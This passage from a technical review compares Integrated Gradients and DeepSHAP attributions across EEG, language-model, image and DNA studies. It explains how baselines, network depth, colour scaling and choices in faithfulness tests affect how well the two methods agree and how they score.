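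Both differences could make IG's class contrast look stronger. Leaving out misclassified segments removes the patients whom the network classified as healthy and the healthy people it classified as depressed. The baseline could matter even more. Suppose the network's score for depression averages 2 for patients, −2 for healthy people and −1.5 for a flat signal. With the flat baseline, IG divides a difference of 3.5 among the channels for an average patient but only −0.5 for an average healthy person. A background set with equal numbers from both groups has an average score of 0, so DeepSHAP divides 2 for the patient and −2 for the healthy person. After taking absolute values, IG would probably show much more attribution in patients, while DeepSHAP would show about the same amount in both groups.

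It is harder to say whether the baseline also explains the different rankings. In a linear network, the choice of baseline would hardly matter, because only the mean of the background set affects the attributions. The waves in 40 unrelated EEG segments mostly cancel when averaged, so at each time point their mean would deviate from zero by only about a sixth as much as a single segment does. The disagreement therefore depends on the network's nonlinearity, which could act through the baselines or through the Rescale rule.

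The permutation result is weak evidence that the baseline isn't the whole explanation. Permutation replaces a channel with real recordings from other segments, much as DeepSHAP compares a segment with real recordings, yet its ranking is close to IG's. IG's rankings also changed little when the researchers varied its baseline, although they didn't try real segments as baselines. Forty baselines may also be too few for stable attributions, since Chen and colleagues needed 1,000 in their experiments. Šarčević and Frid don't report whether DeepSHAP's attributions satisfied completeness, so the software may also have handled some layer incorrectly.

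Their explanation is that Shapley-based methods model how features interact, while gradient-based methods measure local sensitivity. This fits exact Shapley values better than it fits DeepSHAP, which never runs the network on combinations of channels from different segments.

### A small classifier for the same diagnosis

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *E-MDD*, also detect depression from EEG, but find very close agreement between DeepSHAP and IG. They use recordings of 58 people from a different dataset. A large pretrained network called EEGPT turns each four-second segment into 512 numbers, and they add 20 standard EEG measurements, such as the power in each frequency band. They rescale these 532 features to a common mean and variance and feed them to a small classifier with two hidden layers of 256 and 64 ReLUs. They apply DeepSHAP and IG only to this classifier, so the attributions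 stop at the 532 features and don't pass through EEGPT.

They ranked the 512 features from EEGPT by average absolute attribution and compared DeepSHAP, IG and occlusion:

| Comparison | Spearman's rho | Shared features in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP and IG | 0.950 | 17 |
| DeepSHAP and occlusion | 0.948 | 19 |
| IG and occlusion | 0.985 | 18 |

Two unrelated rankings of 512 features would share fewer than one of their top 20 on average. For attributions with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a rho of 0.950 corresponds to a tau of about 0.81. The choice of measure therefore explains little of the gap between this study's result and the values of 0.36 to 0.44 on InceptionTime.

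Network depth is one possible reason for the gap. IG and DeepSHAP give identical attributions when the network has one hidden layer and both methods use the same baselines. This classifier has only two hidden layers, while InceptionTime has six blocks, and the Rescale rule can differ from IG at each additional nonlinear layer.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time, so it ignores interactions between features. It still ranks features almost exactly as IG does, which suggests that the classifier's function is probably close to additive. That would explain why the methods agree. They might agree much less on a two-layer network trained on a problem with strong interactions.

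The baseline is another possible reason. Huang and colleagues don't state which baseline they used for IG. If it was zero, it was also the average training example, because they had rescaled every feature to a mean of zero. This average would be much closer to DeepSHAP's background of 164 training segments than a single arbitrary reference would be.

The features also differ in type. Each of the 512 features is a number that summarises a whole segment, so it has a single attribution. In the InceptionTime study, a channel's score combines the absolute values of the attributions at 400 time points, and many of those attributions may have opposite signs.

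These two studies differ in depth, baseline and feature type, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. They also differ in people, software and number of features. Running IG on InceptionTime with the same 40 segments that DeepSHAP used as baselines would isolate the effect of the baseline there. Running both methods through a deeper classifier on the same 532 features would help to isolate the effect of depth.

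### How signed averages can cancel

Huang and colleagues also average the signed attributions to judge whether a feature generally raises or lowers the depression score. As they describe the calculation, this average should be zero for every feature, apart from rounding error, because the 164 segments they explain are also DeepSHAP's background set. Each segment in a pair therefore serves once as the input and once as the baseline.

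Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of $x_i - b_i$ but leaves the Rescale multipliers unchanged, so the attributions change sign. In the two-input network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the input (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0) has attributions of (4/3, 2/3), and swapping them gives (−4/3, −2/3). All such pairs cancel in the average. The ranking in the table uses absolute values, so this cancellation doesn't affect it.

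The same effect complicates Xie and Al-Moubayed's results in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). They applied a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to the language model GPT-2 Small as it processed film reviews. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review was positive.

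For a linear probe, IG and SHAP ranked the features identically (rho = 1.000). Xie and Al-Moubayed present this as a check on their code, since the two formulas are equal for a linear model. They used an exact SHAP algorithm for linear models rather than DeepSHAP, which would have given the same values.

Their other probe had one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and used 116 of the features. For this one they ran DeepSHAP with the shap library's DeepExplainer, and its correlation with IG dropped to 0.617. IG correlated more strongly, at 0.804, with the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline. They explain that the ReLUs make the gradient depend on the input, so the methods "can and do diverge".

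But IG and DeepSHAP must give the same attributions for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output if they use the same baselines. Xie and Al-Moubayed gave DeepSHAP 100 training examples as a background set and IG the mean of those examples as a single baseline. Apart from the small error in IG's 50-step sum, this mismatch must account for the whole difference between the attributions. Running IG from each of the 100 examples and averaging the results would bring the correlation to almost 1.

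They averaged each feature's signed attributions over 2,000 sentences before taking the absolute value, which may have made the gap larger. The background examples came from the same collection of reviews as the explained sentences, so DeepSHAP's attributions would average to zero if both samples were large enough. What remains depends on which 100 examples were in the background. IG's attributions with the mean baseline need not average to zero when the probe is nonlinear. The 0.617 figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the two methods agree on a single sentence.

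### Rankings of words in deeper language models

Two studies of text classifiers compared rankings for one input at a time. *Order in the Court* (2021) tested IG, DeepLIFT, two SHAP variants and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. It used 500 test examples from each dataset. The average tau between different methods was 0.43 for an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a transformer. These averages leave out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, because the study considers such pairs similar by design.

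The two SHAP variants were DeepSHAP and Grad-SHAP. Grad-SHAP is a form of expected gradients, so comparing the two is close to comparing DeepSHAP with IG. A follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), reports an average tau of 0.04 (standard deviation 0.19) between them for DistilBERT on film reviews, which means their rankings were almost uncorrelated on average.

This is the lowest agreement in any of these comparisons. It fits the idea that the methods agree less on deeper and more complicated networks, but it doesn't establish that depth is the cause. The common DeepSHAP software has no rule for the products in a transformer's attention layers, and Grad-SHAP relies on random draws, whose noise lowers any correlation. Rankings for single sentences are also noisier than the averaged rankings in the two EEG studies, so 0.04 and 0.950 are not directly comparable.

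### Why heatmaps look noisy

Much of the noise in IG maps builds up along the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that most of the gradient there points in directions the path does not follow. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) trace the noise to individual steps along the path. They split each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, and only the part along the gradient changes the output.

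If two pixels both brighten by 0.1 in a step where their gradients are 5 and −4, IG adds 0.5 to the first pixel's attribution and −0.4 to the second's, although the output rises by only 0.1. A heatmap of absolute values would show a total of 0.9. Yang and colleagues instead divide the 0.1 in proportion to the squared gradients, which gives 0.061 and 0.039. The map is cleaner, but it no longer shows that brightening the second pixel lowered the output. Their method also violates linearity.

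Stretches of the path where the logit is nearly flat also add noise. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) show a photograph whose logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path and then levels off. With evenly spaced steps, four fifths of IG's gradients come from this flat part. They add almost nothing to the sum of the attributions, but they can still raise the attributions of some pixels and lower those of others.

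Walker and colleagues weight each gradient along IG's path by how fast the output is changing at that point, which makes the maps visibly cleaner. The weighting breaks completeness, although they say their method keeps IG's axioms. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first fifth of the path and then stays flat, the weighted attributions sum to 5 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

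DeepSHAP doesn't step along a path, so it doesn't accumulate noise in this way. But its multipliers still pass through the same weights as the gradients, and neighbouring pixels can receive large attributions of opposite sign. The choice of background examples adds another kind of noise. If the examples are drawn independently, this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so 1,000 examples leave about a fifth as much noise as 40.

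### Why heatmaps spread out

A background set can also spread attribution over more of the image, because black pixels can receive attribution, which they cannot with a black baseline. If the image shows trousers against black and the background set includes pullovers, the absence of sleeves on either side may count as evidence for trousers. Attribution then falls on areas that look empty, which is useful if the reader wants to know what is missing from the image and clutter if not.

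Pooling layers also affect the area that attributions cover. At max-pooling layers, the usual DeepSHAP software credits the position of each baseline's maximum as well as the input's, so the average over many baselines can spread over the whole window. IG's gradient can also move between positions, but only if the maximum moves along the path from baseline to input. Average pooling, which InceptionTime uses just before its output, is linear, so both methods divide credit equally among all positions at that layer.

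Most studies then take absolute values and add up the attributions across colours or time points. The order of these two operations can reverse a ranking. Suppose one EEG channel has an attribution of 0.1 at all 400 time points, and another alternates between 1 and −1. Adding the signed values gives 40 for the first channel and 0 for the second. Averaging the absolute values, as Šarčević and Frid did, gives 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second.

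This is a realistic concern for EEG because the signals swing above and below zero. The absolute average measures how strongly a channel's individual time points affect the output, and the signed sum measures the channel's net effect. Attribution noise from one time point to the next also raises a method's absolute average on every channel and makes the channels look more alike.

### The effect of the colour scale

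The appearance of an attribution map depends on how the software converts numbers into colours. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, returned to the fireboat photograph and drew its IG attributions with brightness proportional to their values. Only about 500 pixels were visible, and they accounted for 7.7% of the total attribution. The map showed some of the water jets, but not the others or the boat.

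The cause is a long tail of small attributions. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, it took around 150,000 pixels to cover 80% of the total attribution. Gradient times input and another backward-pass method produced the same pattern, so it is not specific to IG.

They recommend clipping, which caps the values at a high percentile. To see three quarters of the fireboat's positive attribution, a viewer has to see pixels 25 times weaker than the strongest one. On a scale from 0 to 255, those pixels have a brightness of about 10 and look black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduces the ratio to 5 and raises their brightness to about 50, but the viewer can no longer tell the top 1% of pixels apart.

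In a retina scan, the unclipped map did not show many of the small haemorrhages that indicate diabetic eye disease. Two ophthalmologists who saw both versions preferred the clipped one. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues also fill small holes and remove isolated specks, but they warn that a network may rely on a speckled texture, in which case the cleaned-up map is less accurate.

They advise looking at the sign of the attributions before dropping it. Negative attributions often lie right next to positive ones along an edge, where they add little information, but sometimes a whole object counts against the class, and that is worth showing.

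These choices can easily make DeepSHAP and IG look more different than they are. If each map is scaled to its own maximum, a single extreme pixel darkens the rest of the map, which then looks sparse and high in contrast. A map without such a pixel looks bright and spread out, even if all its other attributions are identical. A fair visual comparison therefore also requires clipping both maps at the same percentile.

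### Which SHAP produced the picture?

*A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* (Ahmad, Lashari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates several of these problems. Its classifier is a small convolutional network with an attention layer, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. The paper shows IG and SHAP heatmaps for one correctly classified picture from each of the ten classes.

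The IG maps follow the edges of the garments, while the SHAP maps look grainy and scattered. For trousers, both methods highlight the central seam, but SHAP does so more diffusely. A reader might conclude that DeepSHAP spreads attributions over a larger area than IG.

However, this study used GradientExplainer as its SHAP algorithm, which computes expected gradients. The pictures therefore compare IG from one black baseline with IG averaged over a background of 100 training images. Much of each image in this collection is black, and IG could not assign any attribution to those pixels, whereas GradientExplainer could because its baselines were training images. GradientExplainer also draws its points at random, which makes its maps grainier. The researchers took absolute values and scaled every map to its own maximum, so brightness cannot be compared between the two sets of maps.

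Image studies that ran DeepSHAP with baselines similar to IG's found less difference. Zhuo and Ge judged the heatmaps from expected gradients and DeepSHAP to be similar on ImageNet photographs, although their pixel-deletion scores differed widely. This result comes closer to testing the formulas than the Fashion-MNIST maps do, and it gives no reason to expect DeepSHAP's maps to be consistently more scattered than IG's.

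## Which method better reflects what the network uses

Two attribution methods can agree and both misrepresent the network, so researchers also test each method against the network's behaviour. These tests measure faithfulness, which is how well attributions predict the effect of changing or removing features on the network's output. Most tests either remove features from real inputs or use artificial data in which researchers know which features matter.

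### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test ranks the features of one input from the highest attribution to the lowest. It replaces the top feature with a fill value, such as black, and records the network's output for the class. It then replaces the next feature as well, and so on. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the score as

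$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input with its top $k$ features replaced and $L$ is the number of features replaced by the end. A lower score is better, because removing important features should make the output fall early. Gevaert and colleagues stop after 15% of the pixels, since an image with more pixels missing looks less and less like the training data.

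An insertion test instead starts from an image of only fill and restores the real features in order of attribution, highest first. A higher score is better.

In the two-input network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the output for the input (2, 1) is 2. If deleted features are set to zero, deleting $x_1$ first gives outputs of 0 and 0, for a score of 0. Deleting $x_2$ first gives 1 and 0, for a score of 0.5. IG's attributions of (4/3, 2/3) and the exact Shapley values of (3/2, 1/2) both rank $x_1$ first, so both get the better score of 0. The test uses only the order of the features, so it can't show whether the 2:1 or the 3:1 ratio is right.

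Some tests also use the sizes of the attributions. One is Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues used to compare IG and DeepLIFT on random groups of features. All these tests remove features entirely, so a good score does not exempt a method from the impossibility theorem, which concerns small changes to the input.

### When the fill matches the baseline

The fill value in a deletion test represents a missing feature, as a baseline does in an attribution method. A test with a black fill therefore measures importance relative to black. IG with a black baseline also estimates importance relative to black, while DeepSHAP with training images as its background set estimates importance relative to those images. DeepSHAP can therefore score worse on this test even if its attributions are accurate for its own baselines.

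The two-input network shows how much the choice of fill matters. With the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0), DeepSHAP gives (2/3, 5/6) and ranks $x_2$ first. Its deletion score with a fill of zero is 0.5, against 0 for IG with the zero baseline. With a fill of (2, 0), replacing $x_1$ changes nothing because $x_1$ is already 2, so IG's order gives outputs of 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. DeepSHAP's order gives 1 and 1, for a score of 1. DeepSHAP now does better, although only the fill has changed. The formulas also agree on this network whenever the baselines match, so these scores don't show which formula is better.

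In the photograph of a black horse, IG with a black baseline ranks the horse's black pixels below every pixel with a positive attribution, while DeepSHAP with a background of training images can rank them near the top. A deletion test with a black fill can miss the same pixels as IG, because replacing black with black leaves the output unchanged. This lowers DeepSHAP's score for ranking them highly, even if the network relies on the horse's colour. Gevaert and colleagues note that a constant fill may not destroy the information in pixels already close to it.

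The same problem affects sparse data. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose a mean baseline for IG partly because about 87% of their probe's input values are zero, and a zero baseline would give those values no attribution.

Gevaert and colleagues tried three fills: the average pixel value, random values and a blurred copy of the image. On ImageNet, deletion scores with different fills had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. For insertion, the correlation between the average-value and random fills was only 0.54. These correlations were calculated across images for each method and then averaged over methods. They would stay high even if one fill improved every score for a single method, so they don't rule out a bias towards methods whose baseline matches the fill.

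*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) fills with zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, then subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. A baseline that matches the zero fill therefore helps a method only on the deletion score.

### A near tie on birds and satellite images

The most direct recent comparison of the two methods is *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, October 2026). The researchers ran IG with 300 steps and DeepSHAP with 1,000 background samples on three networks. One classifies photographs of birds into 200 species, and another classifies satellite images with 13 colour bands by land use. The third is a segmentation network that marks burnt land in six-band satellite images, and the researchers explained its average logit over the burnt area.

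They divided each image into a grid, 16 by 16 for birds and 8 by 8 for satellite images, and added up each method's attributions for each colour band in each cell. The deletion test removed one band in one cell at a time, while the insertion test restored whole cells.

| Data and fill | Deletion, IG | Deletion, DeepSHAP | Insertion, IG | Insertion, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, mean | 0.0112 | 0.0112 | 0.2895 | 0.2853 |
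| Land use, mean | 0.2097 | 0.2078 | 0.6621 | 0.6614 |
| Burnt land, mean | 0.2160 | 0.2149 | 0.6291 | 0.6321 |
| Birds, zero | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0832 | 0.0802 |
| Land use, zero | 0.1434 | 0.1444 | 0.4983 | 0.4963 |
| Burnt land, zero | 0.1785 | 0.1776 | 0.6140 | 0.6174 |

IG and DeepSHAP each do better in five of these twelve comparisons, and they tie in the other two. Every gap is less than half the reported standard deviation of either score. The researchers applied both methods to the same images, so a paired test might still find a consistent difference, but it would be very small.

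The size of the grid cells affects the scores far more than the choice of method does. On the birds, with the mean fill, IG's insertion score was 0.65 on a 4 by 4 grid, 0.52 on an 8 by 8 grid and 0.29 on a 16 by 16 grid. DeepSHAP's score was within 0.005 of IG's on all three grids.

Adding up attributions within cells may explain part of the tie, because differences between neighbouring pixels cancel. The baselines may explain more of it. IG started from the same mean or zero values that the tests used as fill, but Ma and colleagues don't state what DeepSHAP's 1,000 background samples were. On the burnt land with the mean fill, expected gradients had a deletion score of 0.185, clearly better than IG's 0.216 and DeepSHAP's 0.215. If DeepSHAP had used the same kind of reference samples as expected gradients, one might expect its score to be closer to that of expected gradients than to IG's.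 Its background may therefore have resembled IG's single baseline. If so, the tie shows that the formulas agree, but it is little evidence of how the methods compare as people usually run them.

Expected gradients' lead also depended on the test. Ma and colleagues repeated the burnt-land comparison with ROAD, a variant of deletion designed to reduce the side effects of removing pixels. On ROAD, expected gradients scored 0.1354, slightly worse than IG's 0.1316 and DeepSHAP's 0.1325, though these gaps are within the reported variability.

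The researchers' own method beat both IG and DeepSHAP in every row of the table. It has a built-in advantage, because its attributions for a cell add up to the drop in output when the fill replaces only that cell. The first few steps of a deletion test measure nearly the same thing.

### DNA sequences

IG did better than DeepLIFT in a June 2026 genomics study, which did not test DeepSHAP. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five methods on three large networks trained to predict whether proteins called transcription factors bind to a stretch of DNA. For five of these proteins, they replaced letters of the DNA sequence with "N", the symbol for an unknown letter, in order of absolute attribution.

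On the network examined most closely, IG had the lowest deletion score for most of the five proteins and generally the highest insertion score. For the protein CTCF, however, the probability fell fastest with in silico mutagenesis, which changes letters in the sequence and measures the effect on the output. The decline with DeepLIFT was among the slowest.

The attention layers in some of these networks may have put DeepLIFT at a disadvantage, because the common software has no rule for them. Averaging over a background set, as DeepSHAP does, would not fix that. IG and DeepLIFT still shared more of their top 20 positions than any other pair of methods. On average, the shared positions made up 0.494 of all the positions on either list, which corresponds to about 13 out of 20.

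For the proteins SP1 and TBP, every method had a deletion score close to 1, meaning that the probability hardly fell. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably identified what drives these predictions. For SP1, another possible explanation is that the network relies on the overall proportion of the letters G and C, since SP1 binds in regions rich in them. The prediction would then not depend on any few positions, so no ranking could make the probability fall quickly, and the poor score would be due more to the network than to the method.

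### Earlier image benchmarks

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight image collections. They compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT in detail to see whether averaging over many baselines was worth the extra computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST's handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost every metric.

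The digits are a plausible exception because most of each image is empty, and a background of other digits can assign credit to those empty areas, as it did with the handwritten zeros described earlier. Photographs have no obvious empty state. The typical scores of DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT were very close on all three collections, so a method that does better on 70% of images may do so by only a small margin on each.

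*FastSHAP* (2021), which introduced the method of that name, compares IG with DeepSHAP. The researchers fine-tuned a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Blacked-out regions could confuse this network, so they trained a second one on images with random regions missing. They then removed or restored regions in order of attribution and measured how often the second network chose the class the original network had predicted.

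| Test | IG | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deletion (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, insertion (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Imagenette, deletion (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette, insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.74 |

IG did better at deletion and DeepSHAP at insertion, although on Imagenette the 95% intervals for insertion overlapped. The second network had learned to handle missing regions, so a matching black fill is less likely to explain IG's lead here. DeepSHAP took about six times as long as IG (5.4 minutes compared with 0.9 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images).

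Deletion and insertion can favour different methods because the features that are enough for a network to recognise an object may not be necessary. For example, if a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its body, restoring the head first gives a good insertion score, but deleting the head changes the output little.

In Zhuo and Ge's ImageNet results, DeepSHAP also scored better than IG with a black baseline on insertion, but not on deletion. Expected gradients beat DeepSHAP on both, so DeepSHAP's lead on insertion came from its baselines rather than its formula.

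In the largest of these benchmarks, a method that uses a background set again scored best. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs, medical scans, three-dimensional shapes and other data. The metrics covered faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, and simplicity. Expected gradients scored best overall. It uses IG's formula with many baselines, so the result supports the formula but not the common practice of using a single black image as the baseline.

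Klein and colleagues also checked whether a method ranked similarly across different metrics. For image data, the ranks were similar in a large majority of cases for DeepSHAP and expected gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP differs from DeepLIFT only in averaging over baselines, so the averaging probably made its rank more consistent. However, a method can also rank consistently by being mediocre on every metric.

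### Planting features whose role is known

A planted-feature test does not require removing features and filling the gaps. Researchers create data in which one known signal determines the label and everything else is noise. They train a network and check that its accuracy is well above chance, which shows that it uses the signal, because nothing else in the data predicts the label. They then measure how much of the attribution falls on the signal.

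Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, used simulated brain recordings. They planted signals that differed in timing, frequency or position on the scalp, and added increasing amounts of noise. When the signals differed in timing, the network chose among four classes with 99.5% accuracy at the lowest noise level and 73.7% at the highest, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

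DeepLIFT placed the largest share of its attribution on the planted signals for timing and frequency. Some methods that highlight broad regions matched the scalp positions better, but most of those produced heatmaps that changed little when the researchers randomized the labels or the network's weights. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT overall, but the twelve methods they tested included neither IG nor DeepSHAP. Gradient times input came close behind DeepLIFT, so IG might well have too.

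Shrikumar and colleagues' DNA experiment also used planted patterns and did include IG, but IG and Rescale had the same occasional misses. Neither experiment included DeepSHAP with a background set, so tests with planted features have not yet shown a difference between it and IG.

Real data sometimes have known features too, but a network may not use them. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the stretch of DNA with the highest total attribution overlapped the experimentally confirmed binding site. For all five methods, the typical overlap was above one half for CTCF but close to zero for SP1 and TBP.

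Ma and colleagues ran a comparable check on a land-use classifier. They listed the colour bands that the network ought to rely on for each class, such as near-infrared for vegetation. For both IG and DeepSHAP, the five highest-ranked bands included 46% of the listed bands on average, compared with the 38% expected from choosing five of the thirteen bands at random. Either both methods are poor at ranking bands, or the network uses the listed bands less than a human analyst would.

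### Criteria that contradict each other

Even with the network, the input and the fill held fixed, two reasonable faithfulness criteria can prefer opposite explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026, prove this with a function of four on-off features. The output is 20 when all four are on and 0 when all are off. They compare three criteria:

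- **Infidelity** is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. In this example, the changes consist of switching off one feature at a time.
- **Sufficiency** is how much output is lost when only the top two features stay on.
- **Comprehensiveness** is how much output is lost when the top two features are switched off.

Lower values are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher values are better for comprehensiveness.

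| Attributions | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The attributions (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly match the effect of switching off each feature alone, but the output is only 1 when just the two highest-ranked features are left on.

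None of the three explanations satisfies completeness, since their attributions add up to 18, 10 and 10 instead of 20, so a complete method such as IG or DeepSHAP would not produce them. The contradiction remains, however, when they are made complete by adding 0.5 to every attribution in the first row and 2.5 to every attribution in the other two. The infidelities become 0.25, 21.75 and 24.25, and the top two features stay the same.

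It also arises with the methods in this comparison. In the two-input network at (2, 1), removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1. Gradient times input gives (2, 1), so its infidelity is 0 if the test removes one feature at a time. Infidelity on the same test is 0.28 for IG and DeepSHAP with the zero baseline, and 0.25 for exact Shapley values. If the test also removes both features together, gradient times input predicts a drop of 3, but the output drops by only 2. Its infidelity rises to 0.33, which is now the worst score, compared with 0.19 for IG and DeepSHAP and 0.17 for exact Shapley values.

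A faithfulness criterion can even guarantee in advance which method scores best. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling people why they were refused credit. It reports the factors with the largest exact baseline Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. They construct a faithfulness score that ranks every possible list of reasons in the same order as this procedure does, so exact Shapley values must come first on that score, whatever the lender's model.

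Anyone who claims that DeepSHAP or IG is "more faithful" should therefore state the criterion and justify choosing it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the reader is meant to learn from the explanation. Sufficiency or insertion suits a doctor who wants to know whether a few regions of a scan are enough for a diagnosis, while comprehensiveness or deletion is better for checking whether the diagnosis would stay the same without those regions.

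### Findings that recur and findings that reverse

IG and DeepLIFT tend to perform similarly. On real EEG recordings, *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* places both in the better of two groups, along with gradient times input. Removing less than 10% of the data in order of these methods' attributions brought the predicted class's probability below 0.2. Ma and colleagues found that IG and DeepSHAP also performed similarly on bird and satellite images. The main exception is the large DNA networks, where IG clearly outperformed DeepLIFT.

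Using many baselines also helps both formulas on photographs, but it hurts on handwritten digits. Whether IG or DeepSHAP scores better on photographs can depend on whether the test uses deletion or insertion, and on the network, even when the data is the same. *DeepFaith* (2025) applies ten faithfulness metrics to three ImageNet networks, and IG's average rank ranges from 5.4 on one network to 7.6 on another. A user choosing between the two methods would learn more from running both on their own network, with matched baselines and more than one fill, than from published rankings.
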